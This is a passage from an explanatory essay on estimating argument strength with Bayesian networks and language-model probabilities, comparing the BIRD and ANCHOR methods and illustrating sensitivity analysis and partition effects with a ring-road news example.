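The last two rows used Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the improvement came from splitting the question into factors, since crude figures did almost as well as fitted ones. The test also scores only whether conditions are in the right order, so a system that gave two conditions 0.51 and 0.52 would score as well as one that gave them 0.6 and 0.9. The F1 score therefore doesn't measure whether things a system rates at 80% happen 80% of the time. When Feng and colleagues used the probabilities to choose between outcomes, BIRD beat step-by-step reasoning by 1.5 to 1.7 points with Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. With Llama 2, it did better on one and worse on two.

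*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the assumption of independence. Its system generates many more factors and groups related ones under shared concepts. A second network treats each concept as the common cause of its factors, and the program averages this network's answer with the answer from a network that assumes independence. On a similar ranking test with Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR scored 0.606 and BIRD scored 0.421, or 0.526 when forced to match every condition to at least one factor. The earlier test had left out conditions that BIRD could not match to any factor.

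Modeling the dependence helped much more with the larger language model. Removing the second network lowered ANCHOR's score by 0.090 with Qwen2.5-72B but by only 0.014 with Qwen2.5-32B. Qiu and colleagues warn that the model may invent factors or groupings, and that a system that answers "unknown" less often may give confident wrong answers instead. They recommend human oversight.

Probabilities taken directly from a model seem to be worse. In Feng and colleagues' test, probabilities that the models stated scored about 0.3, no better than guessing, and those based on next-word probabilities scored between 0.23 and 0.27. In Qiu and colleagues' test, newer models scored about 0.45 with either method. All these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

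*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that a model's next-word probabilities apply to wordings, not to states of the world. If a model gives "cancelled" 0.4 and "scrapped" 0.3, neither figure is its probability that the scheme will not go ahead. Someone has to decide which wordings mean the same thing before adding up their probabilities, and even the total only measures how likely the model is to write one of them.

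Missing information in a network can also be hard to see. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes simulated people for persuasion research. One model drafts four beliefs related to a claim, and another scores all 32 combinations of the beliefs and the claim. The program calculates the network's tables from these scores. If a combination of parent values received no probability, the program enters 0.5 in that row, which looks the same as a real estimate of even odds.

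### Are the numbers invented?

Walton and Robert Ennis object that people often can't attach a meaningful number to a premise, and that doing so demands more precision than they have. A figure of 0.8 can suggest that someone measured it. Hahn and Oaksford reply that probabilities exist to express uncertainty, and that users can choose how precise to be. A scale of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, or a range for each premise, may be enough. A sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how much the answer changes, can then show how much precision the problem needs.

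Suppose a reader will rely on the news about the ring road only if its probability is above 0.6.

| Change to the newspaper example | Probability of cancellation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Prior of 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Prior of 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Likelihood ratio of 3 for each report | 0.69 |
| Likelihood ratio of 6 for each report | 0.90 |
| The *Gazette* copied the *Post* | 0.50 |

The invented figures can be quite wrong without changing the reader's decision, but a wrong assumption about the *Gazette* changes it. *BayesL* (2025) describes a query language for such tests. A user can replace one table entry and check whether an answer still passes a threshold.

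This is a good reply to the objection, but varying one input at a time can miss combinations. A prior of 0.1 and likelihood ratios of 3 are each harmless alone, but together they lower the answer to 0.5. Changing the numbers also does not test whether the structure is right. If the translator had never considered that one paper might have copied the other, the table would not include the last row.

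How someone divides up the possibilities can matter as much as the figures. Hahn and Oaksford discuss an urn of white and colored balls in unknown proportions, where half the colored balls are red and half are blue. Someone who treats "white" and "colored" as equally likely gives white a probability of 1/2, while someone who starts from "white", "red" and "blue" gives it 1/3. They answer that drawing balls soon corrects either starting point, and that any formal model depends on how people describe the situation.

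The same choice arises in BIRD whenever a description leaves out a factor. Suppose the only relevant factor is how busy the road is, and the model lists two values for it, "busy", which makes the conclusion 75% likely, and "quiet", which makes it 25% likely. Averaging them gives 50%. If the model instead lists "very busy" and "fairly busy", both at 75%, along with "quiet", the average is 58%, although there is no new information about the site. Unlike the urn, an essay provides no further draws that could correct the estimate.

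Probabilities are therefore safest when they come from counts, such as how often a test misses toxic drugs. When a model has guessed both the figures and the arrows, a range, given with the assumptions that change it, is more informative than a single probability. For the ring road, a checker could report a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 on these figures, depending on where the *Gazette* got its story.
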